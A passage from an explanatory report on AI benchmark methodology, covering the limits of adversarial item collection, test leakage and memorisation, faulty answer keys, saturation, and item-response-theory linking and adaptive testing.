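error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 10%, the order of magnitude of the error falls from 10% to ε², or 1%. But the proof only guarantees an error of at most 11ε², which here is 11%, no better than a single classifier. That bound is an improvement only when ε is below about 9%.

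Further rounds may not improve the vote. For sufficiently flexible classifiers, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds are run. When ε is 10%, each classifier in their example gets 2.5% of all items wrong. These errors include 0.125% of all items that every classifier gets wrong, so the vote gets them wrong too.

The shared items make up only 5% of each batch of errors, so a new classifier can get all of them wrong again and still stay within its 10% allowance. After about 20 rounds, each old batch is such a small part of the pool that a new classifier can even repeat all the mistakes of an earlier one. No weighting of the votes can correct an item that every classifier gets wrong.

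A more complicated design reduces the error to order ε³. It runs three rounds, treats the majority vote of the three resulting classifiers as a single classifier, and adds that classifier's errors to the pool for the next three rounds. After three such groups of rounds, the final classifier is the majority vote of the three group classifiers. Shirali and colleagues prove that this design can't guarantee an error below ε³/2, even though each of the two levels of voting could in principle square the error, which would give ε⁴.

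| Design | Order of the error | Order if ε = 10% | Order if ε = 1% | Proven ceiling if ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | ε | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Three rounds | ε² | 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three groups of three | ε³ | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.054% |

The last column again assumes a representative starting pool. The ceiling for the grouped design is 543ε³, so at an ε of 1% the guarantee is only about twice as good as for three rounds. Organisers have to run all nine rounds one after another, because people might find the same weaknesses in each of the three groups if the groups ran side by side. A third level would take 27 rounds, and the longest real study that Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20.

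### Noise and simulations

Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 10% of all items have random labels with two possible values, and each trained classifier can get within 1 percentage point of the best possible error. Even a classifier that got every item right would disagree with half of the random labels, which is 5% of all items. The real mistakes of each trained classifier add at most another 1%. At least five-sixths of the errors that people collect therefore come from random labels. Since half of the next pool consists of these errors, the share of randomly labelled items rises from 10% to at least 47% in one round.

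The checks in Adversarial NLI should reduce this problem, because other people had to confirm each label in the test sets. But checkers can't settle the label of a truly ambiguous item, and Phang's filters seemed to favour such items.

Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and on 50,000 items from SNLI. They first trained a small model on each dataset and kept only the items it got right, so that zero error was possible. A program then replaced the people, giving more weight to the items the latest classifier got wrong. In 100 runs on the pictures and 50 on the sentences, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero.

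In the picture runs, the error after four rounds hardly predicted the error after 25 (a correlation of 0.18). A better predictor was how closely the early mistakes resembled the bad case from the proof (0.46), which suggests that the bad case matters in practice. However, the models were tiny, with 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the one trained on pictures started at only 73% accuracy, so they are a poor basis for predicting where today's models would stop improving.

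The theory also doesn't establish whether a score on the pool measures ability correctly. Its measure of success is the error on the whole population, which testers normally can't observe. In the model, every new classifier may get 10% of its own pool wrong while the vote becomes much more accurate on the population. Someone who saw only the pool scores would notice no progress.

### What a found failure is worth

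Adversarial items can find weaknesses that ordinary samples miss. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI did no better than 50% on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. Suppose a model fails on one ordinary item in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 items has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, but a person who suspects that particular weakness may find it in a few tries. A system that answers a million questions a day would make the mistake about 100 times. Kiela and colleagues argue that for critical systems the worst case matters more than the average.

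Developers can also use failures to decide what to fix. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled the items in all three development sets by the kind of reasoning they require, so that researchers could see which kinds each model handled worst. Nie and colleagues had earlier found that 38% of a sample of first-round items involved numbers or quantities, compared with under 20% in the third round. The item writers seem to have moved on to other weaknesses as the models changed.

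A collection of failures shows that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. A system that gets one ordinary item in 20 wrong and a system that gets one in 10,000 wrong can both fail the same adversarial item. The 8.1% error rate in the second round of Adversarial NLI doesn't measure how common a weakness is either, because it is a share of statements written by people who were paid extra to fool the model. The same model would probably have had a higher error rate with more skilled writers and a lower one with less motivated writers.

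In Jilk's protocol, a viable item that earlier systems failed can still be very good, because a pass by a new and unrelated system is strong evidence. A failure is weaker evidence if the new system is closely related to the one the writers attacked, since it may only repeat a weakness they already knew about. The tester would need to estimate pass probabilities from other adversarial items, because estimates from ordinary items would make the new system look worse than it is.

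Kiela and colleagues accept that adversarial items alone may give an unnatural picture, so they suggest combining them with ordinary ones, preferably collected from real use. They also recommend testing each new model on all earlier rounds and any good fixed set, because a model that does well on the latest attacks may have lost the ability to handle older ones.

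## How items wear out: leakage, errors and rising ability

Rerunning old items is worthwhile only while they still separate strong systems from weak ones. An item can fail to do this because its answer has leaked, it was faulty from the start, or even fairly weak systems can now solve it.

In the running example, a system passes with probability 0.95 if the claim about it is true and 0.5 if the claim is false. Leakage and general progress both raise the 0.5, which makes a pass weaker evidence for the claim. Progress has this effect because the systems that still fall short are better than they used to be. A wrong answer key lowers the 0.95. If able systems are marked wrong for giving the correct answer, while weaker ones match the key by luck, a pass becomes evidence against the claim.

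In a table of scores, a leaked item looks the same as one that has become too easy, because nearly every system gets both right. Testers can tell them apart by writing fresh items of the same kind and difficulty. A system will do worse on the fresh items if it had merely seen the old answers, but not if it has really improved. Faulty items turn up more often among those the best systems keep failing.

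### How items reach developers

The most obvious way for items to leak is through publication. Once items and answers are online, people copy them into other datasets and web pages, and developers collect those pages as training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search for test items in large collections of web text. In one collection, which ends in 2022, the search found close matches for 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used set of academic questions, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. These matches show that developers could have trained on the items, but not whether any did.

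Items can also be online before the test exists. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, but 16.2% of its entries had matches in the same collection, presumably because its makers reused older questions. Test makers sometimes leak items themselves. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, found that 136 of the 20,160 test items in an earlier set of Taiwanese exam questions also appeared, word for word, in the parts of that set released for training and practice.

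SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in public software projects, so the original repairs were online from the start. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested what models had memorized by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task in different ways over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 was given the repair and could have revealed parts of it in its prompts, so another model checked the worst cases for this.

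A secret item avoids these routes, but to test a commercial model the tester usually has to send the item to the developer's computers. The developer may have promised not to keep it, but the tester can rarely verify this. Although the request doesn't include the answer, a developer who kept the item could pay an expert to solve it.

Each use therefore makes a secret item less useful as evidence. Suppose every use carries a 2% chance that the item ends up in the training data of the next system to be tested. After 30 uses, there is about a 45% chance that it has leaked. If a system that falls short passes a leaked item 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 1.9 to about 1.3, even though the item may still be secret. Jilk's protocol deals with this by moving used items into the baseline.

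### Comparing old items with new ones

*CoEval* (2026) deliberately leaked 200 public science questions to a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by training it to memorise them, and then tested the model on those questions and 100 fresh ones.

| | Memorised questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 53% | about 10 points |
| After training | 100% | 74% | 26 points |

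The model beat GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, on the memorised questions but not on the fresh ones. The gap between its two scores was already 10 points before training, so the paper attributes the remaining 16 points of the final gap to memorisation. With only 100 fresh questions, chance could easily move that estimate by several points. The training also raised the score on fresh questions by 21 points, so the model learned something from the leaked items besides their answers.

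Other testers reword old questions instead of writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. The paper links the larger drops to subjects whose questions are easier to find online. But the link is weak for law, which belongs to a group of professional subjects in which only 12.7% of questions were found online. Rewording can also make a question harder, or cause errors in a model that never saw the original.

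The best-known comparison of this kind dates from 2019, when Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Developers had tuned systems to the old sets for most of a decade, so there was good reason to fear that much of the progress was illusory. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the systems stayed in nearly the same order, and a gain of one point on the old set typically came with a gain of more than one point on the new set. If developers had only fitted their systems to the old test items, the gains on the new set should have been smaller than those on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

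The retest is good evidence for using fixed sets to rank systems, and it shows that a lower score on new items doesn't prove leakage. It is weaker evidence for language models, because image classifiers of that era did not train on vast amounts of web text that might contain the answers. Even so, *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites earlier studies in noting that leakage can inflate scores without changing the order on a leaderboard. The order is most likely to change when some developers have had much more exposure to the items than others, as in the experiment with the small model.

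### What scheduled renewal prevents

Testers can avoid items that a model might have seen if they know when each item first appeared and when the model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, collects problems from programming contests and records each contest's date, so testers can score a model on only the problems newer than its training data. LiveCodeBench adds new problems without dropping the old ones. It grew from 511 problems in the release covering problems up to May 2024 to 880 in the one covering problems up to January 2025, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

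Using only recent problems makes the test much smaller. For a model whose training data ended in September 2024, only 167 of the 880 problems were new. If the model would solve 70% of problems like these, chance typically moves its score by 3.5 percentage points on 167 problems, compared with 1.5 on all 880.

The method also works only if someone keeps adding problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release as of July 2026 had 1,055 problems and ran only to April 2025. All of them predate the cutoff of a model trained on data up to June 2026.

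LiveBench replaces its questions and holds back the newest ones, which protects them better but leaves fewer old questions for comparing models over time. Comparisons across releases then depend on how hard each release is. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 158 benchmarks and had to merge LiveCodeBench's snapshots into larger groups by assuming they were equally difficult.

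Renewing items can't stop developers from practising on old items of the same kind, which ARC Prize believes happened with its early puzzles. Drawing items from real work may help. For example, DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* tests AI agents on diagnosing and repairing newly reported crashes in the core of the Linux operating system.

A fixed set can offer similar protection if nobody knows the answers yet. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Epoch AI keeps a public list of the conjectures solved since then, 17 so far, and compares the solution dates with the models' training data. As of 29 October, every solution was newer than the latest published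 training cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested. The protection will weaken as more solutions appear, but users can see when each problem is solved.

### Items that were faulty from the start

Contributors to an open pool can write items faster than reviewers can check them, and even careful checking misses many flaws. When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a function, and rejected correct repairs that used a different name.

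That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a system without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. The audit doesn't give an error rate for the whole set, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks based on o3's failures and didn't examine the other 362.

Leakage also helps models pass flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. An equally good programmer who had never seen the project would probably have failed.

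OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, and AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set is broken and retracts the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author reported this to the maintainers but got no reply.

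The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some tests accept incomplete work, so errors can raise scores as well as lower them.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Scores rose across the board but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, so the rankings were more reliable than the scores, as with ImageNet.

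### Finding errors from the pattern of answers

Once many systems have answered an item, their answers can show whether it is faulty. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They described each item with a curve:

P(model's answer matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models near that difficulty. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability c, often by guessing, and an extremely strong one does so with probability d. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item's curve twice, with d set to 1 and with d set to 0, and flagged the item if the curve with d set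 to 0 fitted better.

They flagged 874 items and had GPT-5.4 check them by weighing several strong models' judgments about each one. Excluding items with no clear answer, GPT-5.4 judged the answer key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. It judged 81% of all 874 wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of unflagged items. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, at 91.5% of the top 200.

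These figures may be too favourable, because an AI judge is likely to make the same mistakes as other strong models. If they all give the same wrong answer to a sound question, the method will flag the question and the judge may wrongly confirm that it is faulty. But Land and Bikel also read the top flagged items themselves and found recurring causes of errors. Some test makers had applied mechanical rules, such as accepting any answer that met a format requirement, and others had copied errors from older tests.

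Wrong answer keys can help detect leakage, since a system that reproduces them may have seen them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to judge other models' answers) agreed with the suspect keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether it had trained on the items or its developers had tuned it too closely to the tests.

The results of such methods depend heavily on which models supply the answers. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had groups of six models answer each item 20 times, and flagged items on which weaker models did better than stronger ones. Depending on the group of models, they flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Land and Bikel flagged only 6 of the 165 items they used from GPQA's most carefully checked part. Many of Hu's models were small, and on very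 hard questions weak models may guess while somewhat better ones choose the same tempting wrong answer, so the weak models score higher. Hu and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof of an error.

This kind of audit often comes too late for an open pool. In Land and Bikel's data, precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 97% with 57 models but only 71% with seven. By the time dozens of models have answered a new item, the tester has probably sent it to many developers.

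### When systems outgrow the items

A test can have sound, secret items and still become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how well 60 language-model benchmarks still separated the five best models:

index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

They counted a benchmark as saturated if the index was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 were. To keep very large tests from dominating, they calculated the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n, and the count is sensitive to this unusual choice. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 10,000 items. Their method gives a standard error of about 4 points and an index of 0.78, so the test counts as saturated. The ordinary formula gives 0.4 points and an index of almost zero. Switching to the ordinary formula left the benchmarks in a similar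 order, but when they were sorted into five bands, only 18% stayed in the same band. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so a test that is still too hard for every model can count as saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to have higher indices, though the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping test items private. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private items, so this evidence is weak. In any case, keeping items private can't stop models from becoming more able.

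Huang and colleagues measured how quickly a test's intended difficulty became outdated. One of their tests has 1,696 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, chosen from 2,665 because at least one of seven models got them wrong. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the chosen questions, the intended band. Huang and colleagues fixed this set of models on 24 August 2026.

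The band held for about six weeks. By 14 October, the public leaderboard listed 108 models, of which 22 scored above the band, the best at 91.6%, and only 29 were still inside it. But the questions still separated the models, with scores spanning 91 points. Some of the lowest scores came from models that did not follow the required answer format. Among those that did, scores spanned 66 points.

The six-week figure probably overstates how fast models improved. All seven reference models had openly available weights, and some were old, so the strongest commercial models might have scored above the band on the first day. Still, the result shows that a test can remain useful for comparing models long after a statement such as "good models score about 60%" is out of date. Deleting the questions that every model answered correctly lowered the top scores by only 0.6 to 3 points, so keeping a test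 difficult mostly requires adding harder questions.

### Rules for running an open pool

Reviewers should check items before scoring begins. People who haven't seen the answer key should answer each item first, because their disagreements can reveal ambiguities that the item's author missed. Review takes money and time, and the items get older in the meantime. It also gives reviewers early access, so a reviewer with ties to a developer could leak the items.

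Every item needs a date, and every score should be published with the version of the pool and of the scoring rules. Until 14 October, Huang and colleagues' leaderboard scored answers more leniently when a model ignored the format, and correcting this changed 185 of 215 published scores. Each new version requires running old systems again, but some are no longer available. Without new runs, someone has to link the scales of the two versions before their scores can be compared.

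Keeping some items secret lets testers check whether scores on public items are inflated, but a small secret set reveals only large leaks. If a system scores around 80% on 1,000 public items and there are 100 secret ones, its scores on the two sets must differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Secrecy also hides errors from outsiders. Epoch AI has published only twelve of FrontierMath's problems, so few people could have spotted mistakes in the rest. Some developers may also get more access than others. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

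Organisers should record every removal and the reason for it. Epoch AI keeps the first version of FrontierMath available alongside a list of changes, and Huang and colleagues published a list of 2,180 exam questions they withdrew, mostly because they relied on missing pictures. Such a list can reveal items that were still secret, but without one, organisers could quietly remove items that a favoured system fails.

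Removing items can be unfair even when every removed item is faulty. Suppose two systems each get 800 of 1,000 items right, and reviewers examine only the first system's failures. They remove 60 faulty items, half of which the second system had passed. The first system's score rises from 80% to 85.1%, while the second's rises from 80% to only 81.9%.

Limiting each contributor's share of the items protects against a similar bias. Suppose a company writes 300 of 1,000 items, and its own system gets 95% of them right while a rival gets 70%. If both get 80% of the other items right, the company's system leads by 7.5 points. If the company could write only 50 of the 1,000 items, the lead would be about 1.3 points. But a limit may exclude good items from the most productive authors, and a company can get around it by submitting items under several names.

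Whoever decides which items enter the pool can do more damage than any single contributor. A developer that funds the pool could favour formats that suit its systems, and a critic in charge could admit mainly items that current systems fail. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing items before running any system on them, and by keeping the people who choose separate from developers. But some errors come to light only through the scores, so organisers can't rule on them before running the systems. So when reviewers investigate a system's failures, they should also check a random sample of the items it passed.

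## Keeping scores comparable as items are added

When a system's average score falls, either the system has got worse or the items have got harder. Suppose a system has an ability of 1, on a scale where a system has an even chance of answering an item correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty. On three items of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, the system should average about 70%. If the testers add two items of difficulty 2 and 3, its average falls to 50%, although the system hasn't changed. A better system, with an ability of 1.5, would average 58% on the five items, so it would seem weaker than the first system to anyone who compared its score with the 70% from the old test.

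Psychometricians deal with this by putting the ability and difficulty estimates from different versions of a test on one scale.

### The Rasch model

The figures above come from the simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them. It is 50% for an item at the system's own level, 73% for an item one unit easier and 27% for an item one unit harder.

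The model can separate ability from difficulty because the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is ability minus difficulty, θ − b. Suppose system A gets one item right on 73% of attempts and a second item right on 50%, which are log odds of 1 and 0. System B gets the same items right on 50% and 27% of attempts, which are log odds of 0 and −1. The second item is one unit harder than the first for both systems, and A is one unit ahead of B on both items. We can therefore compare the items without knowing the systems' abilities, and compare the systems without knowing the items' difficulties.

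In most tests each system answers each item only once, so software has to estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. It starts with rough guesses, then adjusts each system's ability until the formula predicts as many right answers as the system gave. It adjusts each item's difficulty in the same way, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If every system passes an item, its difficulty estimate never stops falling, because a lower value always fits slightly better. The ability estimate for a system that fails every item keeps falling for the same reason.

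The answers also don't determine where zero is. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps unchanged, so testers have to choose a zero point, often the average ability of the systems tested. That choice causes problems when the group of systems changes, because the average can change and move the zero point. In one example from *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026), an examinee's estimate moved by 69% of the spread of scores when analysts recalibrated the items on a different population.

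### Linking two versions with anchor items

Anchor items appear in both versions of a test, so testers can use them to measure how far the zero point of the ability scale has moved. For example, testers might calibrate three anchors on last year's systems and again on this year's, setting the systems' average ability to zero each time.

| Anchor | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Shift |
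|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

All three anchors look 0.4 easier. The questions haven't changed, so this year's systems are probably 0.4 more able on average. To convert from the new scale to the old one, the testers add 0.4. A new item with a difficulty of 1.1 on the new scale has a difficulty of 1.5 on the old one, and a system with an ability of 0.6 on the new scale has an ability of 1.0 on the old one. The gap between them is still 0.5, so the system has a 38% chance of answering the item correctly on either scale. If the testers converted the system's ability but forgot to convert the item's difficulty, they would predict 48%.

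The testers can also turn a system's ability back into a percentage, which is easier to understand. A system with an ability of 1.0 on the old scale should average about 70% on the three items from the start of this section, even if it never took them.

Real anchors never shift by exactly the same amount. If each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the average shift of three anchors has a standard error of about 0.24, and the average of 30 anchors about 0.08. This error affects every converted result in the same direction, so adding new items doesn't reduce it. It can also build up if a tester links each year's version only to the previous one. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, the standard error after ten links is about 0.32.

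### How Duolingo recalibrates a changing bank

The Duolingo English Test is a language exam for people, with a bank of tens of thousands of items. Software writes items and predicts their difficulty from their content, so the items can be used before many people have answered them. Refitting one model to the whole history of answers at every update means processing more data each time, and the data may eventually exceed a computer's memory. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how to analyse each period's answers once and then combine the results.

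First they calibrate each quarter separately. Each calibration produces about 1,000 draws. Each draw is a plausible set of difficulties for all the items, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain those difficulties are.

Next they link each quarter to a reference quarter. The model allows the size of the unit to differ between quarters as well as the zero, so the conversion has two constants:

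ability on the reference scale = A × ability on the quarter's scale + B

For each anchor, the model gives a curve of expected score against ability. The software first fits a rough link repeatedly, each time dropping the 10% of anchors that deviate most from it. It then chooses A and B so that the two quarters' curves match as closely as possible, giving more weight to anchors with more answers and limiting the influence of anchors that fit badly.

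The software repeats the matching for each of 200 draws and converts each draw with its own A and B. If the anchors leave the link uncertain, the converted difficulties vary more across draws. A single conversion based on the averages would leave out that uncertainty.

Finally they combine the quarters, which requires a correction because each quarter's estimate already includes the prior, here the difficulty that the software predicted from the item's content. Suppose the prediction for an item is 0, but people's answers in every quarter point to a difficulty of 1. Measure the weight of each piece of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, and suppose the prediction has a precision of 4 and each quarter's answers have a precision of 5. Each quarter's estimate then has a precision of 9. Multiplying four such estimates together gives 36, which counts the prediction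 four times. The right total is

36 − (4 × 4) + 4 = 24

The uncorrected estimate is 0.56 with a standard error of 0.17, and the corrected one is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.20. Counting the prediction four times therefore pulls the estimate too far towards the prediction and makes the standard error too small. In practice the prior differs from quarter to quarter, so Jewsbury and colleagues remove each quarter's prior and put back a single combined one. For some items with few answers, the subtraction leaves zero or negative precision, and the method uses the prediction instead.

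They compared this with a single analysis of all the data, using four quarters with hundreds of thousands of test takers each. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.998. The quarters' average abilities differed by at most 0.08 units. The combined estimates still slightly understated the uncertainty, with standard deviations 2% to 9% smaller on average than in the single analysis, depending on the kind of estimate and the number of answers. This is good evidence that the shortcut reproduces the full analysis, but weaker evidence that the scale stayed fixed, because leaked items could bias both analyses.

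Much of this carries over to AI. Testers can calibrate each release of a test separately, link the releases through anchors, carry the uncertainty of the link into the results and count prior information only once. But Duolingo has far more test takers than there are AI systems, and different people take its test each quarter, as the method requires. AI testers often run the same few dozen systems in every period. Multiplying the results from each period together would count much the same evidence several times, making the item difficulties look more certain than they are.

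### Linking tests of AI systems

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues use a simpler method that suits AI benchmarks. For each dataset, they group similar items and take one typical item from each group as an anchor. When a new dataset arrives, they estimate the difficulties of its items while keeping those of all earlier anchors fixed, so old results stay valid and nobody has to rerun old models.

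This method was tested on more than 400 language models by adding six well-known benchmarks one at a time, and then the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average, and the error did not build up as the suite grew. Choosing the anchors that separated models most sharply gave clearly worse predictions, because such items cover only a narrow range of difficulty. The method's advantage over averaging a random sample of items was largest for small samples. On the six benchmarks, with 25 items per dataset, the correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.88 for the method and 0.82 for random sampling. With 200 items, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.96.

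The experiment simulated the arrival of these datasets, which already existed, by adding them in random order. It therefore shows that the arithmetic of linking works for language models, but not how well anchors keep scores comparable after developers have had years to train on them.

Systems tested on both old and new benchmarks can also link the scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts models from 2024 to 2026 on one scale using results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose benchmarks changed during that time. It treats each version of a benchmark as one large item. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, has scores on 17 of these items, from all three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also uses each benchmark's average score, because results on single questions are often unavailable. One drawback of this approach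 is that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same.

Scores on two tests can be linked by giving both tests to the same AI systems. This would be risky with people, who may learn or forget between the tests, but a model doesn't change if its weights and settings are fixed.

### Choosing the most informative items

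Once the items are on a scale, a tester can give each system the ones that reveal most about it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do this with a model that adds a second number for each item, its discrimination a (the sharpness in Land and Bikel's curves):

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item's information about a system is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the system's chance of passing it. For a given discrimination, information is highest when P is 50%. An item that the system has a 50% chance of passing gives about as much information as 25 equally discriminating items that it has a 99% chance of passing.

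Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models, with a separate scale for each benchmark. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during training, choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers. As with other adaptive tests, the likelihood calculation does not need to account for how the items were chosen.

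They compared three methods. To see how well a score reflected ability beyond the test, they used it to predict the model's rank on another benchmark meant to measure the same ability. They also measured noise by dividing the score's total movement between successive points in training by its overall change. A score that only rose would have a noise of about 1.

| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Noise, 10 items | Noise, 500 items |
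|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage right | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Estimating ability accounts for more than half of the improvement in rank error. Choosing the items makes the scores steady, and with 500 items it accounts for all of the reduction in noise.

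The method also rarely picks faulty items, since these tend to have low discrimination. A random sample of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 among 100 chosen by the method. It also postpones saturation. Late in training, one model's percentage score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had stopped rising, but its estimated ability was still going up.

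The savings matter most when each item is expensive. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) tested adaptive task selection on SWE-bench Verified, where a full run can cost hundreds of dollars. It used an agent's results on 25 selected tasks to predict the share of all 500 that the agent would solve, with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. Using the share solved on 25 random tasks as the estimate gave an error of 7.0 points.

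As in any adaptive test, the item bank limits how precisely a model can be measured. Items that none of the 102 models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. A new model that can solve half of them will get an imprecise ability estimate, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the item estimates with results from new models.

### Writing new items only when the bank runs out

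Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, present Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that starts with a calibrated item bank and generates new items only for a system that the bank can't measure well. They built banks for four skills: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer when a user pushes back.

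Nine openly available models serve as a reference panel. Each answered every item 40 times, and these answers determine each item's difficulty on a separate Rasch scale for each skill. An item stayed in the bank if at least one of the nine passed it on 20% to 80% of attempts, which left 183 to 416 items per skill.

A new model first takes an adaptive test drawn from the item bank. If its estimated ability lies within the range of the nine panel models, the test ends. If it lies outside, a search program writes new items by combining a plain request with features that change its difficulty, such as a limit on the length of the answer. After each attempt, the program learns which combinations bring the new model's pass rate close to 50%. Each panel model then answers every new item 40 times, which places the items on the existing scale.

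The scale was fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues removed one panel model at a time and recalibrated, the removed model's ability estimate moved by at most 0.08 units. Individual items were less stable, and 5% moved by more than about 0.3 to 0.5 units, depending on the skill.

They also tested five models from families outside the panel. In seven of the 20 combinations of model and skill, the model was outside the panel's range, and they report results with new items for six of these. The estimates from the short adaptive test and the whole bank differed by an average of 0.68 units before the new items were added to both, and 0.31 afterward. The difference shrank in five cases and grew in one. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the two estimates now share about 50 items.

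There are two reasons for caution about the new items. First, the search is a mild form of selection on outcome, so the set may include items on which that model is unusually weak or strong for its level. Second, the panel may be too weak to estimate the difficulty of very hard items accurately. The strongest model outside the panel's range had an estimated ability of 3.6 at refusing harmful requests, while the best panel model had 1.05. The best panel model would pass an item of difficulty 3.6 only about 7% of the time, or about three times in 40 attempts, so the item's estimated difficulty would depend on a handful of passes.

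Placing 50 new items takes 18,000 panel answers. That is cheap for short questions but not for programming tasks that take hours.

### Combining rankings when most results are missing

The results for a growing pool of items soon have large gaps, because few models take every item. Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBENCH to Test Them All*, propose merging the items of many benchmarks into one expanding pool, from which users can draw a test on any topic. The benchmarks score answers in different ways, such as right or wrong, a number, or a person's preference between two answers, so ONEBench keeps only each item's ranking of the models that took it.

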